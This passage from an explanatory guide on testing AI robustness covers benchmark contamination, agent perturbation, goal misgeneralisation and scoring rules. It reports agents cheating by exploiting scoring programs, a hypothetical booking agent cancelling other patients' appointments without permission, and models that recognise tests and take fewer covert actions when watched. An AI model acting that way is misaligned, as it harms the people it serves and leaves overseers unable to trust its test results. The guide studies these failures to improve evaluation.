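This is possible because a small group of images can outweigh a larger one if the models differ more on it. Suppose 77 of 100 X-rays come from the reversed group. An older model gets 60 of those 77 right and 10 of the other 23, while a newer one gets 57 and 22. The newer model gets more right overall, 79 to 70, although it does worse on the group that makes up more than three quarters of the images.

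The researchers searched for images with a negative correlation, which could by itself explain why they found some, so they used one group of models to select the images and a separate group to check the result. Random selections of images kept the strong positive trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The search also found little in a set of 3,929 sketches of objects, where only 250 showed a clear reversal. The method can pick out the images only after many models have classified them, so a hospital couldn't have used it to plan a test of a single product.

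The 77% is also easy to misread. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This means they had the lowest average accuracy over that group, not that they misdiagnosed 75% of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their general claim before publication. The preprint states that the positive trend is "often" a product of averaging over different kinds of input, while the published abstract states that it "can be".

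In the X-ray study, models that were better overall did worse on some groups of patients, including those with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central part of the chest. A hospital that breaks its results down by diagnosis could notice such a pattern without OODSelect.

### One robustness test in place of several

Adding one test to a measure of in-scope accuracy is probably not enough, because Corso and colleagues found that the five properties they studied were largely independent. These were in-scope accuracy, detection of out-of-scope inputs, performance on shifted inputs, resistance to deliberate deception, and reliability of confidence scores. The few exceptions seemed to be specific to one data set. Corso and colleagues connect this independence to underspecification, since training a model to do well on one property leaves the others free to vary.

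This is consistent with the close correlation that Miller and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Corso and colleagues used the retention ratio for shifted inputs. On the line with a slope of 0.7, a model that scores 95% in scope retains 92% of its performance, and one that scores 80% retains 90%. The shifted scores follow the in-scope scores exactly, but the ratio barely changes, so with ordinary variation it would have little correlation with accuracy.

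According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the comparison, almost every change the researchers made to model training improved only one property. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected robustness to shifted inputs but did not clearly improve confidence scores or the detection of out-of-scope inputs. The main exception was starting from a pre-trained model, which slightly lowered in-scope accuracy but improved the other four properties. Models pre-trained on both images and text did best.

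Because the properties are independent, developers can probably improve one without damaging the others. But CSET also concludes that improving the measured properties may not improve unmeasured ones, including performance in real use. It therefore advises regulators against a single test of reliability, and suggests that they decide which properties matter for each use and test those. Corso and colleagues also average the five properties into one score, which is useful for comparing training methods but would let high accuracy elsewhere offset missed out-of-scope inputs.

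Even tests of the same property can't always replace each other. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on blurred ones.

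## Language models and agents

The developers of the dictation program know which recordings they trained it on, and they wrote down its scope. A tester can't easily tell which inputs are in scope for a general-purpose language model, because it will attempt tasks as varied as a letter to a landlord, a tax question and a Java program. The tester also can't easily tell which inputs resemble the model's training data, because developers rarely disclose that data.

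Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) say in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a Fraunhofer IAIS white paper, that it is practically impossible to describe all the possible inputs to a foundation model systematically, the way engineers do for a car's operational design domain. Developers instead compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But Mock and colleagues still want separate tests for each application built on a model, and this solves much of the problem of defining which inputs are in scope. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to book appointments can list the requests the booking system should handle, even though the underlying model can respond to many others.

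It is harder to tell whether a test input is new to a language model. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so the training data may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A tester without access to the training data has to look for it indirectly.

One way to test a language model on questions it didn't see in training is to use questions written after its developers collected the training data. Another is to write new questions and keep them private, although testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. The tester can also rewrite a public question, for example by changing the names and numbers, and check whether the score falls. All three methods share a weakness with ImageNet-V2, because the new test items may be harder than the old ones.

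### Private questions

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems that became a standard test for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues investigated how much models' scores on GSM8k depended on memorisation in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write similar problems without help from any language model, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

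The researchers tried to match the difficulty of GSM8k. Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed about as many steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After this check and a quality audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8k, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size.

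Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, although they were so weak that they probably had little room to do worse on either.

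Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed the most consistent drops, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. But this explained only about a third of the variation in the drops, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

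A small drop in score on new problems doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorisation, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the public ones. The buyer can rely on the score on new problems whether or not the training data were clean.

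### Rewritten questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated the problems in *GSM-Symbolic* from templates, because writing over a thousand by hand takes a lot of work. They made the templates from 100 GSM8k problems and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, giving 5,000 variants. They also made a version with an extra, irrelevant clause. For example, one problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

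They tested 25 models. These four show the range of results:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In a well-known study, Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Their evidence from changing the names and numbers in test questions is weaker than it looks. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight.

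The main statistical problem is that 50 variants of one problem aren't independent, any more than 20 words from one Austrian speaker are. Długosz and colleagues used a model that allows some templates to be harder than others. In symbols, with $x = 0$ for an original problem and $x = 1$ for a variant, the chance $p$ that a language model solves a problem from template $j$ is

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + u_j + b\,x$$

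where $u_j$ is the template's own difficulty and $b$ is the effect of rewriting. They then estimated the uncertainty in $b$ by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also not significant under a different set of statistical assumptions, though they doubt that such tests add much to their argument.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which can make the arithmetic harder. Zhang and colleagues had removed problems to avoid a similar difference. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, half of the remaining significant results lost significance. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt, and for five of the eight models it wasn't significant with any of four alternative prompts.

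The other models' scores may also have dropped, since a test with only 100 templates can easily miss a drop of a few points. The reanalysis also left out the irrelevant clauses, which caused by far the largest drops. GPT-4o lost 32 points when the clause was added to problems it could otherwise solve, and neither memorised answers nor larger numbers could explain most of that loss. The models in both studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

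### Whether robustness follows from skill

Language models sometimes change their answer when someone rewords a question. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this problem largely goes away once a model is good at a task. If they are right, testers could often skip the unexpected inputs and rely on the model's score on in-scope inputs.

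In one study, nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) answered 100 questions from each of six data sets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two settings for the randomness of the output, and three options for adding meaningless clutter (including none). A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across the 54 pairs of model and data set, the average score accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

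On film reviews, for example, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of reviews. For comparison, if a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each of a review's 24 versions, it would get all of them right only 48% of the time ($0.97^{24}$). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough for older, easier tasks.

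Doing better than the 48% expected by chance may only mean that the model's mistakes are concentrated on a few difficult reviews, because its answers to different versions of the same question are not independent. For example, a model that always gets the same 97 of 100 reviews right and the same three wrong is 97% accurate and perfectly consistent.

Much of the correlation also comes from comparing easy data sets with hard ones, whereas a buyer usually wants to compare models on one task. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by only about one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

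Measuring robustness by consistency can also reward failure. As further support, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score varies between versions. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% correctly but had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model, answered 47% correctly and had a robustness of 0.59. The score of a model that almost always fails has little room to vary, so a robustness test needs a minimum score.

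All 24 versions of a question have the same meaning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not extend to changes in meaning, deliberate attacks or models that use tools. Even with film reviews, the least consistent model changed its answer at least once for 19% of the reviews, so whether a model is reliable enough depends on what it is used for.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far a request can be reworded before a model's code behaves differently. For each of 900 requests for Java programs, they generated paraphrases by replacing words with others that tend to appear in similar contexts. They gave the model the most similar paraphrase first, then less similar ones, until the resulting program behaved differently from the one for the original request. This took fewer than 17 attempts per request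 on average, so the method is practical for ordinary testing.

On average, replacing two or three words in the prompt was enough to make a model write an incorrect program instead of a correct one. Fewer replacements were needed when the program was more complex or involved advanced topics, such as running several processes at once. This fits the idea that robustness depends on how well a model can do the task. But the four models tested (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon) are much less capable than current ones.

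Some of the paraphrases also changed the request. In one example, a request to replace a "character" in a text became a request to replace a "protagonist". Paul and colleagues included such wording on purpose because users make mistakes, but a human programmer given the same request might also write the wrong program or ask what the user meant. A tester who wants to measure robustness to rewording should first have people check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing.

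A better test of the claim comes from current models working as agents, which means that they carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files and using software. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They ran each task in its clean form and in 12 altered forms. An alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, and it affected one of four things: the user's request, the instructions for the job, notes from earlier work, or the description of a tool. These are some of the results on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law:

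| Model | Clean tasks | Altered tasks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |

The model with the best clean score lost almost half of it, and two models with identical clean scores ended up 18 points apart. On average, the ten models lost 21.8% of their score on this benchmark and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of ordinary software. Xu and colleagues found that models that did better on a general measure of ability tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

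The comparison covered only ten models, so it could have missed a real relationship between skill and robustness, and 25 tasks give a very uncertain score for any one model. Even so, the evidence that more skilled models are more robust is far too weak to justify skipping the robustness test. The claim holds best when easy tasks are reworded, and it is a poor guide to choosing an agent that will receive incomplete or incorrect information.

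### Agents that succeed at the wrong goal

An agent can remain competent in an unexpected situation and still do the wrong thing. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

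Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues a goal that only matched the intended one during training. Made-up scores for 100 levels of each kind show how the choice of KPI can hide it:

| KPI | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the end | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Collected the coin | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

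A tester who recorded only whether the agent reached the end would call it robust. While the coin is at the end, the two KPIs always give the same result, so in-scope testing cannot show which goal the agent has learned. The tester needs a KPI that measures the intended goal and a set of unexpected inputs on which pursuing the likely substitute does not achieve that goal. Developers can use the same idea in training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when it was somewhere other than the end in a small share of the training levels.

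Language model agents can fail in a similar way without a flaw as simple as the fixed coin. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on buying products from simulated online shops. Each request had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the user's requirements. One version of the shop was neutral, while the other steered customers towards certain products through methods such as sponsored listings, search rankings, late extra charges and urgent messages. The request, products and prices were the same in both versions, so comparing them isolated the effect of steering.

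Across five families of models, the agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the steering ones. On a harder set with 2,112 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop and in none of 50 in the steering shop. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a valid but inferior product, so it would have scored 100% on a KPI that counted valid purchases.

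In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so prominence affected what they chose as well as what they looked at.

The test is harsher than many real shops because the steering never favours the best product. Its 50 attempts covered only five different tasks. Higher reasoning effort also helped on an easier set with about 70 products per task, where GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in the steering shop in 52% of attempts at low effort and 90% at high effort. But the 90% did not predict the result on the harder set, where the agent never bought the best product. Instructions to settle the user's goal before browsing and check the choice before buying raised its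 success rate there from zero to 80%, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

### How to score cheating

Some agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. The tester then has to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure, over 270 hours with cheating scored as success, and about 71 hours under a third scoring method.

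METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The exact values therefore matter less than the range, because the rule for scoring one kind of behaviour changed the result more than twentyfold.

In a robustness test, the rule can even change the direction of the result. Say an agent attempts 100 in-scope tasks and 100 unexpected ones, and cheats more often on the unexpected ones:

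| Result | In-scope tasks | Unexpected tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 50 | 40 | |
| Cheated | 30 | 45 | |
| Failed | 20 | 15 | |
| Score if cheating is failure | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Score if cheating is success | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
| Score if the tester leaves cheating out | 71% | 73% | −1 point |

Counting cheated attempts as successes measures how well the agent satisfies the scoring program, an extreme case of a proxy becoming a target. Leaving them out inflates the score of an agent that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures is right for a buyer who needs finished work, but it can underestimate the agent's ability, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The tester should choose the rule in advance and report the cheating rate separately, because a rise in that rate from 30% to 45% is important under any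 rule.

### Indicators to add to task success

Suppose a hospital's booking agent has to find each patient an appointment within a week. On in-scope requests, the calendar has free slots and the agent succeeds 95% of the time. On unexpected requests, the calendar is full and the agent still succeeds 95% of the time, but in 40 of 100 cases it does so by cancelling another patient's appointment. The hospital could not use the agent because of these cancellations, even though its success rate did not drop.

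The most important extra KPI is the rate of unauthorised actions, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does something it has no permission to do. To measure it, the tester has to write down the agent's permissions before the test and check the logs of successful attempts as well as failed ones. Unauthorised actions that a security measure blocked should count too, since the agent may also work in places without that measure.

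The hospital should set a maximum rate at which the agent may cancel other people's appointments, one for in-scope inputs and one for unexpected inputs, rather than limit the drop in performance between the two. An agent that cancels other people's appointments equally often on both sets shows no drop, however often that is.

Other KPIs cover different gaps in task success:

| KPI | What task success can miss |
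|---|---|
| Cheating rate | The agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work |
| Share of best outcomes | The agent completed the task with a poor result, as in the steering shops |
| Share of incomplete requests where the agent asks for the missing information | The agent guessed and happened to be right |
| Cost per success | The agent succeeded only after a long and expensive struggle |

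Xu and colleagues provide evidence for the last two. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance more than any other alteration, and an agent could recover only by asking for what was missing. They also read the records of 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the clean one. The model rarely questioned the altered information and often passed errors on without checking them. The sample is small and covers only one model, which they chose because its performance dropped the most on APEX-Agents.

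Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded on a clean one. The median hardly changed, because a few very long attempts caused most of the increase. Testers should therefore report the highest token counts as well as the average. Otherwise, a hospital could approve an agent without knowing that it occasionally runs for hours on one request.

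### When the model recognises a test

All of these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for the dictation program, but a language model may recognise signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy task. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, both scores can be too good.

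The performance drop can't reveal this problem if it affects both sets equally. Suppose the booking agent recognises every request as a test and cancels another patient's appointment in 1% of cases on each set. In real use, it cancels another patient's appointment in 5% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones. The measured difference is zero, but the real difference is 15 percentage points. The agent might also recognise only the unexpected set, because testers often have to invent unusual situations. It could then appear to behave better under unexpected conditions than under ordinary ones.

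There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 data sets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. Both models and people were better at recognising tests when the records showed an agent at work.

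However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not act differently if it does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides evidence that this recognition can affect behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied how much of this awareness the reasoning contained, the model took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

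Those experiments tested for misconduct, which a model has an obvious reason to avoid under observation. They are weaker evidence about ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, where the model would normally try to give the right answer anyway. Both studies also used models that are now out of date. Newer models may be better at recognising tests, but neither study can show how much better, or how often recognising a test changes what they do. Reading a model's reasoning can show that it recognised a test, but can't rule this out when the reasoning doesn't mention one.

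The tester can make a test harder for the model to recognise by building it from real requests, with the patients' details removed, and using the same software and instructions as in daily work. The tester can also check whether the model can distinguish test requests from real ones, and whether it recognises one test set more easily than the other. The strongest check is to measure the same KPIs in actual use, at first with a person approving every action that could do harm. If the booking agent tries to cancel other patients' appointments in 1% of test cases and 5% of similar real ones, the hospital should not rely on the test result, whether or not evaluation awareness is the cause.
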